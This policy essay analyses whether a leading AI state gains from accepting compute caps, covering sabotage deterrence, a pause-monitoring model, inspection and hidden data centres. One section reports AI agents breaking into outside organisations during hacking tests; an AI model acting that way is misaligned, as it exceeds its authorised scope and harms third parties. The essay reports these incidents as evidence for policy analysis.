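Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies and say only that they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The companies they describe count a disaster only as lost profit. A government that also counted deaths would find restraint easier to justify.

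### What went wrong in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April.

The leader probably does meet such failures first. Breaking into a well-defended company takes skill, and the best Chinese model of the summer was significantly weaker than its American rivals at cyber tasks. The leader also suffers the harm from discovering these failures, while its competitors can learn from whatever it discloses. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, expects that damaging AI incidents may become persistent with advanced systems, and argues that a country's benefit from AI depends on what remains after subtracting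 the harm they cause.

But these cases come only from companies that discovered their failures and disclosed them. Chinese developers may have had similar incidents and kept quiet. Some of the breaches also began with mistakes in setting up a test, which a developer could make even without time pressure.

The incidents are even weaker evidence about catastrophe. The damage was limited, and the companies could still stop their systems. Nobody can derive the 15% in Roussel and colleagues' model from a handful of incidents, or use them to tell whether C is nearer 1 or 10. They do show that frontier developers sometimes fail to contain their own agents, which is a good reason to want more time. But companies could take some of that time without an international agreement.

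### Why a promise may not calm a rival

A follower may be afraid even if the leader's AI works perfectly. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (James Fearon, 1995) and *War as a Commitment Problem* (Robert Powell, 2006) explain why such a fear can lead to war when both sides would prefer peace. A state that is growing stronger cannot easily promise not to exploit its strength later, because nothing will hold it to the promise once it is strong.

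Suppose two states are arguing over something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 20 (the numbers are invented). Today each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting. Both would do better with a peaceful split of 60 for the leader and 40 for the follower. But if the leader is about to build a superintelligence that cuts the follower's chance of winning to 5%, the leader will soon be able to demand everything. The follower then has no reason to believe it will get its 40, so it prefers the 30 it can expect from fighting now.

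The leader could hand over some of the 40 in advance. Powell showed that this fails when power shifts so quickly that payments in the meantime can't make up for the later loss. A sudden jump in AI capability could be such a shift.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it after it had gained overwhelming power. One possibility he mentions is training American AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build systems without that rule. He doubts that the United States would restrict itself so tightly, and China would also need a way to check that the rule was still there.

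A cap instead delays the shift in power, which makes the promise less necessary. As long as the leader cannot quickly build the system its rival fears, the rival has less reason to attack.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to threaten each other's most dangerous AI projects with sabotage rather than let a rival dominate them. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state could escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, and finally to bombing data centres or power stations. They think something like this standoff is already the default, and that inspections and agreed warning steps could make it less dangerous.

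The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, but a state could sabotage a project because the project threatened it, even if no one had attacked first. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja compare such sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They most want to deter fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with almost no human involvement.

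*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists some precedents: American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. None of the targets had a nuclear arsenal that could destroy the attacker. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, so states are willing to treat data centres as military targets. But Iran was already in conflict with the United States, and an unprovoked Chinese strike on American soil would be a much larger step.

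### Would anyone carry out the threat?

A serious objection is that China would not risk a nuclear war over an American AI project. In the example above, if each side's losses from a war were 60 instead of 20, the follower could expect 50 − 60 = −10 from fighting. It would do better to wait, even if it then lost everything in dispute. Nuclear weapons may also protect the follower against a leader with superintelligence, which would make the shift in power smaller.

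There are also practical doubts about enforcing limits by force. Geopolitics of AGI's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that intelligence on a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that any such plan assumes outsiders can detect dangerous progress and stop it in time. David Abecassis, also of MIRI, fears that autonomous AI research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. He doubts that sabotage would deter a determined state anyway, because the state would lose little more than the project it was being asked to abandon.

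Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never specified the threshold, and no rival has tested it. A state could also begin with minor sabotage to show that it was serious.

This seems to me the wrong place to look for certainty.

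The leader has a reason to care about sabotage even if it thinks an open attack is very unlikely, because less drastic forms of sabotage are more plausible. States already launch cyberattacks on each other without starting wars.

Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance that China causes the delay and the United States backs down. They also imply about a 17% chance that China causes the delay and the United States presses on, which is probably the most dangerous outcome. These are one analyst's judgements, and the three estimates may not be independent. But the American lead is only about six or seven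 months, so successful sabotage could erase it without a missile strike.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also think preventive war is unlikely. They find that a state is more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent a rival's. The leader could therefore be the attacker as well as the target. This complicates the case for a cap that lets the follower catch up, because the leader might fear losing its lead and be tempted to strike first.

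The leader could instead try to make itself harder to hurt. RAND has proposed a strategy called AGI Rideout, in which the United States makes its AI industry more resilient and prepares defences against AI-enabled weapons without restricting the pace of progress. This would help against accidents and cyberattacks whatever China did. But *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a frightened rival could threaten them only with missiles.

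### An agreement that mostly binds the leader

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a fictional scenario to show how fear of an attack could produce very unequal terms. An American company working with the government builds an AI system that can do almost any job a person can do remotely. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and no other state manages to steal the system. China fears that the Americans will use it to build something far more capable, and threatens war if they continue.

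To avoid a conflict that could turn nuclear, the two governments agree to let China check that American AI development is moving slowly. The United States does much less checking in return because China has so little compute. China might also receive the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains.

Scher and Thiergart offer this as a plausible story, not a forecast. They set it in early 2026, and nothing like it happened then. The story still shows what a leader might gain by accepting inspections that its rival largely escapes. The United States would keep its chips and its existing system, and China would have less reason to attack.

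The United States would still find the terms hard to accept, because if a threat of war wins China one concession, China might make the same threat again. The United States would also need to know that China was not using the slowdown to build up a hidden stock of chips, so even a mostly one-directional agreement would need some inspections in China.

The leader's gain also depends on the form of the cap. A limit on how the leader uses its chips could give its developers time to work on safety, but it might do little to reassure a rival. A deep cut in the number of chips would reassure the rival more, because it would lengthen the leader's breakout time (from 14 days to 145 in the earlier example) and let the rival wait and see before doing anything drastic.

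## How much of its lead is a verified limit on rivals worth?

The leader would want to know that its rival had slowed down too. The value of that knowledge depends mostly on the leader's response window, the time it has to detect and answer a violation before the violation becomes decisive. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan estimates this window for a pause in which two states stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. He then asks how much inspection each state would pay for.

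### How long a paused lead lasts

Gan's follower starts six months behind the leader. It does some research of its own and also picks up the leader's methods, which he calls diffusion. If the follower's own research closes a fixed amount a of the gap each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share δ of whatever gap G remains, the follower catches a leader that has stopped after

months to catch up = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

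Diffusion slows as the gap shrinks because the follower has less left to copy. If diffusion is initially 3.9 times as productive as the follower's own research, a six-month lead takes about 12 months to close. Gan's full model also gives 12 months, with diffusion initially supplying 81% of the follower's progress.

The window for detecting cheating shrinks during the pause because both states keep adding chips. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that started cheating after one year would catch up in 8.61 months, and one that started after two years would catch up in 5.74 months. Inspectors who needed ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

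Twelve months is probably too high an estimate for the United States and China. Gan takes the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Together they imply that the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's pace, which the leader could match with 1.7% of its compute. China can use roughly a tenth as much compute as the United States. If Chinese developers got as much from each chip as American ones, the square-root rule would put their own research at about 32% of the American pace. The model gives 9.1 months when the follower's own research runs at 27% of the leader's pace and 7.6 months at 42%, with diffusion reduced to match.

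### What each state stands to gain

Each of the two states in the model either pauses or advances. Y is the value a state places on survival, Z is the extra value of full control over advanced AI, and s is the state's share of that control. The chance of catastrophe is p₀ if neither state advances, p₁ if one does and p₂ if both do. Developing AI lowers a state's payoff by c, and pausing lowers it by d.

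| Outcome for one state | Payoff | Baseline value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both pause | (1 − p₀)(Y + sZ) − d | 2.5 |
| It advances secretly and the rival does not respond | (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c | 3.2 |
| Both race | (1 − p₂)(Y + sZ) − c | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | (1 − p₁)Y − d | 0.6 |

The baseline sets Y at 1, Z at 4 and s at one half. It sets the three risks at 10%, 20% and 40%, and the costs at 0.8 for developing and 0.2 for pausing. Gan chose these numbers for illustration and says that no evidence guides the choice of values for Y and Z.

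Without monitoring, each state does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would get if both paused. The difference of 1.5 is the most either would give up to make a pause work. Lower risk accounts for 0.9 of it and saved development costs for the other 0.6.

### How much inspection is enough

Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would turn up a violation. A cheat escapes detection throughout a window of w months with probability e^(−mw). If it escapes it gets 3.2, and if the other state catches it in time, both go back to racing and it gets 1.0. It is better off complying when

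2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5, so m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w = 0.383/w

At the start of the pause, when the window is 12 months, m must be at least 0.032 findings a month, or about one every 31 months. Monitoring costs each state 27 × m, or 0.86 at this rate. Neither state would pay more than 1.5, which limits m to 0.056. That rate is enough only while the window is longer than 6.89 months, and the follower's catch-up time falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause.

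| Change to the baseline | Last month in which the pause can hold |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Inspectors also verify equal safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower's own research runs at 27% of the leader's pace | 8.0 |

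If monitoring cost half as much, the pause would hold for as long as the model applies. The pause lasts 36 months, so after month 31.8 the leader would restart on schedule before a rival that cheated could catch up. Even where a pause can hold, both states may race if each expects the other to.

At the baseline level of monitoring, inspectors would have only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. In theory that is enough to deter cheating, because a cheat has a lot to lose, but a government would have trouble defending a treaty with such a low detection rate. Raising the chance of timely detection to 90% would require 0.19 findings a month and cost about 5.2, more than three times what either state gains from the pause.

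The model may also overstate the danger from a violation, because it assumes that being overtaken during the pause is decisive. In Gan's own simulation, even when the follower cheats from the first day and meets no response for 36 months, the leader is still first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It restarts on schedule and gets there in month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead would matter if the follower could use it to do something decisive, such as launch a crippling cyberattack.

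A leader can also fear a race too much to enforce the agreement. When Gan replaces the baseline risks with those from his simulation, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, and the leader would rather let a cheating rival overtake it than restart. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the pause can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

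### The smallest share worth accepting

These payoffs can also show how much control a leader might give up. The following calculation uses Gan's formulas for a case he does not report. Suppose the leader expects 0.7 of the control in a race, and the other baseline values stay the same. Racing is worth

0.6 × (1 + 0.7 × 4) − 0.8 = 1.48

A deal that leaves the leader with a share x is worth

0.9 × (1 + 4x) − 0.2 = 0.7 + 3.6x

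The leader breaks even when its share, x, is 0.78/3.6, or about 0.22. If monitoring lowers its payoff by 0.86, the break-even share rises to about 0.46. The leader could therefore accept a much smaller share than it expects to win if it believes racing raises the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 40%.

| Leader's belief | Break-even share before monitoring | Break-even share after paying 0.86 |
| --- | --- | --- |
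| Racing carries a 40% risk | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Racing carries a 40% risk, and the deal saves no development cost | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Racing carries a 15% risk | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Racing carries a 15% risk, and the deal saves no development cost | 0.65 | 0.89 |

For each percentage point by which the leader lowers its estimate of the race's risk, its break-even share rises by about one point. If it puts the risk at 15%, it would need a share of 0.72 after paying for monitoring. That is more than it expects from the race, so it would refuse even a deal that preserved its whole advantage. Two officials who agree about China and inspection could still disagree about a cap because one puts the risk of a race at 40% and the other at 15%.

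Development costs also matter a good deal. A limit on training might save the state's developers money, but the state would save nothing if it spent as much on other AI work. A government that cared only about control, so that Z far outweighed everything else, would break even at 0.47 if it put the risk of a race at 40%, and at 0.66 if it put the risk at 15%.

Under a common ceiling, the leader might have more than half the control even with half the chips, because it would still have its existing models and better methods.

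At a 40% risk, a follower that expected only 0.3 of the control would get 0.52 from racing and 0.6 from waiting, so it would drop out, and the leader could carry on alone without any deal. The break-even shares in the first two rows therefore apply only if the leader expects its rival to race anyway. A rival might do so if it thought a race was less risky. At a 30% risk, for instance, racing would be worth 0.74 to it.

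### When a smaller share makes the deal last

The leader's share also affects how tempted the follower is to cheat. Gan considers a case where the leader would win 0.6 of the control in a race and keeps 0.6 in the pause. The follower then has less to lose by cheating, and the pause can hold only until month 2.9.

Suppose instead that the leader would win 0.6 in a race but accepts 0.5 in the deal. By the same formulas, the pause could then hold until about month 17. Leaving monitoring aside, the concession lowers the deal's value to the leader by 0.36. But a more satisfied follower takes less monitoring to deter, which saves the leader 0.29 at the start. With monitoring included, the deal is worth 1.51 to the leader instead of 1.58, and racing is worth 1.24.

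The leader has a selfish reason to accept a tighter cap, because it gives up a little at the start and gets more than a year of extra restraint from its rival. The exact figures depend on invented payoffs, but the reasoning holds as long as the follower is less likely to cheat when it gets a better deal. If the leader's share fell too far, however, the leader would become the one tempted to cheat, and the follower would want more inspections in the United States.

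### Why more chips for the follower shorten the window

Giving the follower more control is safer for the leader than giving it more compute. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and at the baseline price the pause can't start. At half that price it could start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

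This is an argument against equalising stocks by selling chips to China or waiting for it to build up. A common ceiling at the follower's present level differs because the follower could no longer add chips. By Gan's equation, it would then need about 15 months, instead of 12, to catch a leader that had stopped. But the leader would have less compute to respond with. The model assumes that restarting in time restores the leader's position, which is less plausible if the leader has scrapped most of its chips than if it has only switched them off.

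### Stopping the clock

The window shrinks because compute grows, so the two states could keep it open by agreeing to stop adding chips. Gan tests slower growth but doesn't report a complete freeze. His equation for the follower's progress gives the following results, in months needed to catch a paused leader:

| Compute during the pause | Cheating starts at once | After one year | After two years |
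| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles every six months | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| Frozen from the start | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| Frozen after one year | 12.0 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Frozen after two years | 12.0 | 8.6 | 6.6 |

Freezing chip production from the start adds three months to the first window and stops it from shrinking. A freeze after two years comes slightly too late at baseline costs, because 6.6 months is less than the 6.89 the deal requires. Negotiators who paused training now but left chip production for later would lose much of the benefit.

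The freeze would have to cover the secret programme too, because the follower's catch-up time would keep falling if it could add more hidden chips. Better algorithms would also shorten that time, and the table assumes that nobody outside the two states' research programmes improves them.

### What inspectors can see

The leader already watches its rival. Harack and colleagues think satellites and spies can show the broad outline of another state's AI effort, such as its investment in compute and power stations, but can't reliably show what its chips are computing. A large data centre looks much the same from above whether it is serving customers or training a forbidden model.

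States have often managed without inspectors when they could count the weapons from outside. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point to the naval treaties between the world wars, which limited large warships and had no inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear about any new one before long. American and Soviet talks on freezing their nuclear forces failed in 1964, but similar talks, SALT I, succeeded a few years later, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos. A limit on the number of very large data centres might work the same way, but a limit on training would need people or equipment inside the buildings.

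Inspectors can also look for research that needs few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100s provide, and satellites could not find a project that small.

The researchers are easier to find. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide do work relevant to the most advanced models. Under an agreement, inspectors could interview them, and auditors could work full-time inside AI companies, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. Inspectors could also demand short-notice access to a suspicious site. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members this right, but none has ever used it.

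### When inspection exposes too much

The same access could also be used for spying, and Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is rare. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but if it reveals too much, the state doing the monitoring may gain more from exploiting what it learns than from keeping the deal. When no level of access meets both conditions, the states keep arming even though a deal would leave both better off.

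By 1996 Saddam Hussein had suspended Iraq's weapons programmes, but he continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that hid the programmes also handled his personal security, so inspections could reveal how he was protected while the United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

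States can have ordinary things to hide. In the early 1930s Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. If France had found out, it would have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

An American data centre may hold model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), new training methods and the work of intelligence agencies. Gan's cost of monitoring covers only resources, not the damage if any of this leaks. His equation gives a rough idea of that damage. If inspectors took home enough to double the rate of diffusion, the follower's catch-up time at the start of the pause would fall from 12 months to about nine, and deterring it would take about a third more monitoring.

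Better inspection methods can reduce the problem. Early in the negotiations for the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, but it later decided it could not accept these at its own sites. Negotiators settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor at one missile factory that could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

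Harack and colleagues propose something similar for AI. Simple verification devices in each data centre would record evidence about its computations, and a separate data centre that both states had checked would analyse the evidence without showing the secrets to either state. Scher suggests having an AI system read developers' code and report only violations, though inspectors would have to make sure nobody had tricked it or shown it the wrong code. States could also use neutral inspectors, but Coe and Vaynman warn that a rival may infiltrate them, as happened in Iraq.

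### Does the more open state learn more?

During the Cold War, American officials believed their country's openness put them at a disadvantage. The Soviet Union could learn a lot from American newspapers and public records, while the United States had much less public information about the Soviet Union. Coe and Vaynman found that this imbalance made the United States more eager for inspections and the Soviet Union more reluctant.

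The same probably applies to the United States and China. American data centres are documented in building permits, company accounts and news reports, so Chinese inspectors would confirm much that their government already knew. American inspectors in China would learn more that was new, so equal access would help the United States more in judging whether the other side is complying.

Inspections would favour China on technology. The American lead depends partly on methods that Chinese developers haven't yet copied, and an inspector is more likely to see something worth copying in the more advanced laboratory. In a 1951 report, the CIA considered a similar choice and recommended limiting inspections to protect American secrets, even though it thought only inspections could show whether the Soviet Union was complying.

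The leader should therefore prefer inspections that count chips and measure how they are used, and resist those that let foreigners read its code. Counting and measuring chips would give it most of the information it needs about China while exposing less of the technical knowledge that China lacks. If the Chinese government understood this, it might well ask for something in return.

### Hidden chips under a low ceiling

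As the earlier example showed, hidden chips shorten breakout time most under a low ceiling, so a low ceiling requires closer inspection. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero.

Suppose the two states accept a common ceiling, and the follower hides another 100,000 H100-equivalents. By the square-root rule, its research would run faster than the leader's by the following amounts:

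| Common ceiling | Follower's actual compute relative to the leader's | Follower's research speed relative to the leader's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000,000 | 1.01 times | 1.005 times |
| 1,000,000 | 1.1 times | 1.05 times |
| 100,000 | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 10,000 | 11 times | 3.3 times |

Under the lowest ceiling, the leader might discover the violation in time but still be unable to keep up. A low ceiling lengthens breakout time, but the extra time is worth much less to a leader that can't rule out a hidden site of this size.

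### How small a site could stay hidden

Satellites may miss sites smaller than about 10,000 H100-equivalents even when nobody is trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site with 10,000 uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

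The figure of 10,000 comes from a single study of a program that searches satellite images. The program found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better by combining satellite images with electricity records, informants and intercepted messages.

Concealment makes limits on rivals harder to verify. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to hide. They estimate that around a million chips can't be traced to an owner, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden site.

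Power would be one difficulty for anyone building a secret data center. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. They point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so a state might be able to produce enough power secretly.

A state building a secret data center would also need somewhere to put it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but only under demanding conditions, because large training runs need extensive hands-on maintenance. Technicians could reach the chips much more easily in a mine or an artificial cavern, and the state could pass off the digging as ordinary construction, but such a site might be easier to detect once it was running. The two states could let each other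 place underwater microphones where a submerged site seemed possible.

A state can spread its hidden chips across several sites. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across several data centres with little loss of efficiency. Several sites, each just below the size that satellites can reliably find, could then replace one large site.

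Whether a site of 10,000 chips matters depends on what the agreement forbids. At the rate used in the earlier breakout example, the site would take about four years to complete a training run of 5×10^26 operations, which gives inspectors plenty of time. It could complete a run of 10^24 operations, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in about three days. A leader that wanted such a low threshold could not rely on finding the building and would have to hope that a worker reported it. Scher suggests offering whistleblowers large rewards, and asylum for their families.

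## Does restraint by the leader win cooperation from other states?

A leader trying to find hidden chips would need help from other governments. Smugglers move chips through third countries, Chinese companies rent them in South-East Asia, and inspectors can enter a foreign data centre only if the host state lets them in. The United States could pressure or pay other governments to help. It might also win their help by accepting stricter limits than it asks of others.

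### Why states follow rules

Restraint might win cooperation by making the agreement legitimate, meaning that other states believe they ought to follow it. Hurd's *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* distinguishes this motive for obeying rules from fear of punishment and self-interest. States may consider a rule legitimate because of what it requires, or because of who wrote it and how. A leader could therefore seek legitimacy by accepting a tighter cap or by giving other states a real say in drafting the agreement.

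Punishment also works, but Hurd argues that it takes a lot of resources, because the enforcer has to watch constantly and can expect little obedience when it stops watching. The resentment it causes also makes states less likely to comply willingly later.

Legitimacy helps the leader only if other states act on it. More of them might sign the agreement, leaving developers fewer places to move to. Chip-making states might check buyers more carefully. Host governments might admit inspectors without a long dispute, and more states might support penalties against a violator.

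### Whose help a cap would need

| State | What it controls | What a cap might ask of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan | Fabrication of almost all advanced logic chips (TSMC) | Report every buyer and refuse undeclared orders |
| Netherlands | The most advanced lithography machines (ASML) | Stop sales to undeclared chip factories |
| South Korea | Two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix and Samsung) | Report where the memory goes |
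| Japan | Other chipmaking equipment | Match the Dutch restrictions |
| Hosts of foreign-owned data centres | The buildings and their power supply | Admit inspectors and identify customers |
| China | Its own chips and chip factories | Accept limits and inspections at home |

Taiwan would be awkward to include because China claims it as its own territory and would probably refuse to sign a treaty alongside it. Taiwan's obligations might therefore need a separate arrangement.

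The United States already gets help with its export controls from some other states without limiting itself. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of the controls, describes Japan and the Netherlands as unwilling participants that still resist parts of them. In 2026 a US House committee advanced the MATCH Act, which aims to align allies' controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones.

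Under export controls, these suppliers lose Chinese customers but can sell as much as they like to American ones. A cap on the number of chips would reduce their American sales too, and a tighter American cap would reduce them further. The Dutch or Taiwanese government could think such a cap fair and still oppose it. A limit on training would probably hurt suppliers less, because American companies could still buy chips to serve their users.

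### How a strong state can gain by binding itself

The political scientist John Ikenberry has made the best-known case that restraint can benefit a leading state. *After Victory* (Ikenberry 2000) considers a state that has just won a major war. The state can dominate weaker states, abandon them, or try to use its advantage to build an order they accept. The third option works only if weaker states stop expecting to be dominated or abandoned.

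The winner of a war can reassure weaker states by joining institutions that limit how it uses its power. In return, they accept rules that favour the winner and are hard to undo. Ikenberry calls this strategic restraint. His main example is the United States between 1944 and 1951, when it led the creation of the United Nations, NATO and the Bretton Woods financial institutions, although it could have dealt with each weakened country separately.

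These institutions reduce what a state can do with a temporary advantage, so the states that fall behind know they won't lose everything. An AI agreement that did the same would address the fear that a leader with superintelligence could demand whatever it liked.

Ikenberry expects such bargains to be easier when power is very unequal, because the leader has more to offer and weaker states have more to fear. But the leader also has to want one, and the United States has less reason to hurry while its lead in chip production is growing.

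The history also fits China less well than it fits America's allies. Ikenberry argues that democracies make more credible commitments, partly because outsiders can see how they make decisions and try to influence the outcome. He thinks a security guarantee proposed after the Napoleonic Wars failed mainly because the states involved, most of them undemocratic, could not bind themselves. America's allies after 1945 were mostly democracies, and they also wanted protection from the Soviet Union. Ikenberry admits that the Cold War makes it hard to tell how much the postwar institutions contributed, and he relies on their survival after it ended as evidence.

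The United States won this cooperation without giving up its nuclear weapons, and it tried to restrict other states while leaving itself as free as possible. The example therefore supports limits on how a leader uses its chips better than it supports scrapping them.

### What other states would call fair

China has long held that the states with the largest nuclear arsenals must make deep cuts before it joins them. It has some grounds for this position. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites an estimate of 12,241 warheads worldwide in January 2025, with 90% in American and Russian hands. That leaves about 1,200 among the other seven nuclear-armed states. If China applied the same principle to compute, the United States would have to make cuts alone before China joined.

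On AI, the Chinese government has put more weight on equal rights. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposes blocs and supply restrictions that hinder them from doing so. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), written by three research assistants there, applies a similar idea to chips, predicting that China will not accept conditional American licences as a substitute for fair market access.

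These two claims lead to different caps, though a common ceiling could satisfy both. Equal percentage cuts or a freeze on chip production would preserve the American advantage, so they would satisfy neither claim.

Developing countries might prefer the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" from the 1992 UN climate convention. It holds that all states must act, but rich countries should take the lead because they have emitted more and can afford more. The argument that rich countries can afford more carries over to AI fairly well. The argument about past conduct is weaker, because old emissions still warm the planet, while the main danger from AI comes from systems that nobody has built yet. A follower could build one as easily as a leader once it caught up.

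Climate agreements also show why a leader would want an end date for any special treatment. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding targets only for richer countries, a division the US Senate had already opposed. China had no target, and within about a decade it was the world's largest emitter.

Other states could object to an agreement that both the United States and China liked. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let American and Chinese inspectors refuse permission for large training runs, which other governments might see as two powers dividing AI between them. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University tries to answer this objection in advance. He writes that no framework can work without both countries and that major powers should lead by example, but denies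 that he wants a "G2".

### What happened under the nuclear treaty

The closest test of whether restraint wins cooperation is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. The five recognised nuclear states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Many of the states without nuclear weapons think the five have not kept this promise.

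Knopf's *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2012) reviewed the arguments over whether disarmament by nuclear states would help stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The Belfer Center's summary of the review, *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, separates two possible effects. Nuclear states' behaviour might directly affect another state's decision to build a bomb, and it might also affect whether other states help stop that state from building one. David Shorr, quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in 2009, relied on the second, indirect effect. He did not expect American cuts to change minds in Iran or North Korea, but thought they would help Washington gather support for pressure on both.

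Knopf concluded that signs of commitment to disarmament probably help, but only modestly. The strongest reason he found was that people who feel unfairly treated may refuse to cooperate even when refusing hurts them. A government may likewise withhold support for stricter rules that would make it safer. He also considered the risk that American cuts might frighten allies who rely on American protection into seeking their own weapons, but he thought Washington could manage this by consulting them.

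Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, found no evidence that a smaller American nuclear arsenal wins cooperation from other states. For 1945 to 2011, he found no relationship between the number of American warheads and other states' attempts to get nuclear weapons, their sensitive nuclear assistance to others, or votes on non-proliferation in the UN Security Council.

This is good evidence that cutting warheads does little by itself, but weaker evidence about other forms of restraint. Knopf had already argued that non-nuclear states care more about policies than warhead totals, and he suggested that the US Senate approve the treaty banning nuclear tests. A dataset of warhead numbers would not capture the effect of approving it. If governments judge AI restraint in the same way, they may give the United States little credit for scrapping chips while it builds faster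 ones.

The timing of events is also inconclusive. Scheinman (2020), in *Making Sense of the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide*, points out that Iran and North Korea accelerated their nuclear programmes while the United States and Russia were making large cuts to their arsenals. But in the same period South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up those they had inherited. The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also extended it indefinitely. The end of the Cold War could explain both the American and Russian cuts and some of these successes.

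Scheinman found it easier to trace the harm from perceived unfairness than the benefit from restraint. Non-nuclear states have blocked proposals to make stricter inspections the standard and to discourage states from abusing their right to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They say they should not take on new duties until the nuclear powers do more to disarm.

### Complaints and conduct

Governments can have other reasons for blocking stricter rules. Many that complain about slow disarmament also claim a right to enrich uranium, which can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. They would resist limits on enrichment even if they were satisfied with the nuclear powers' progress.

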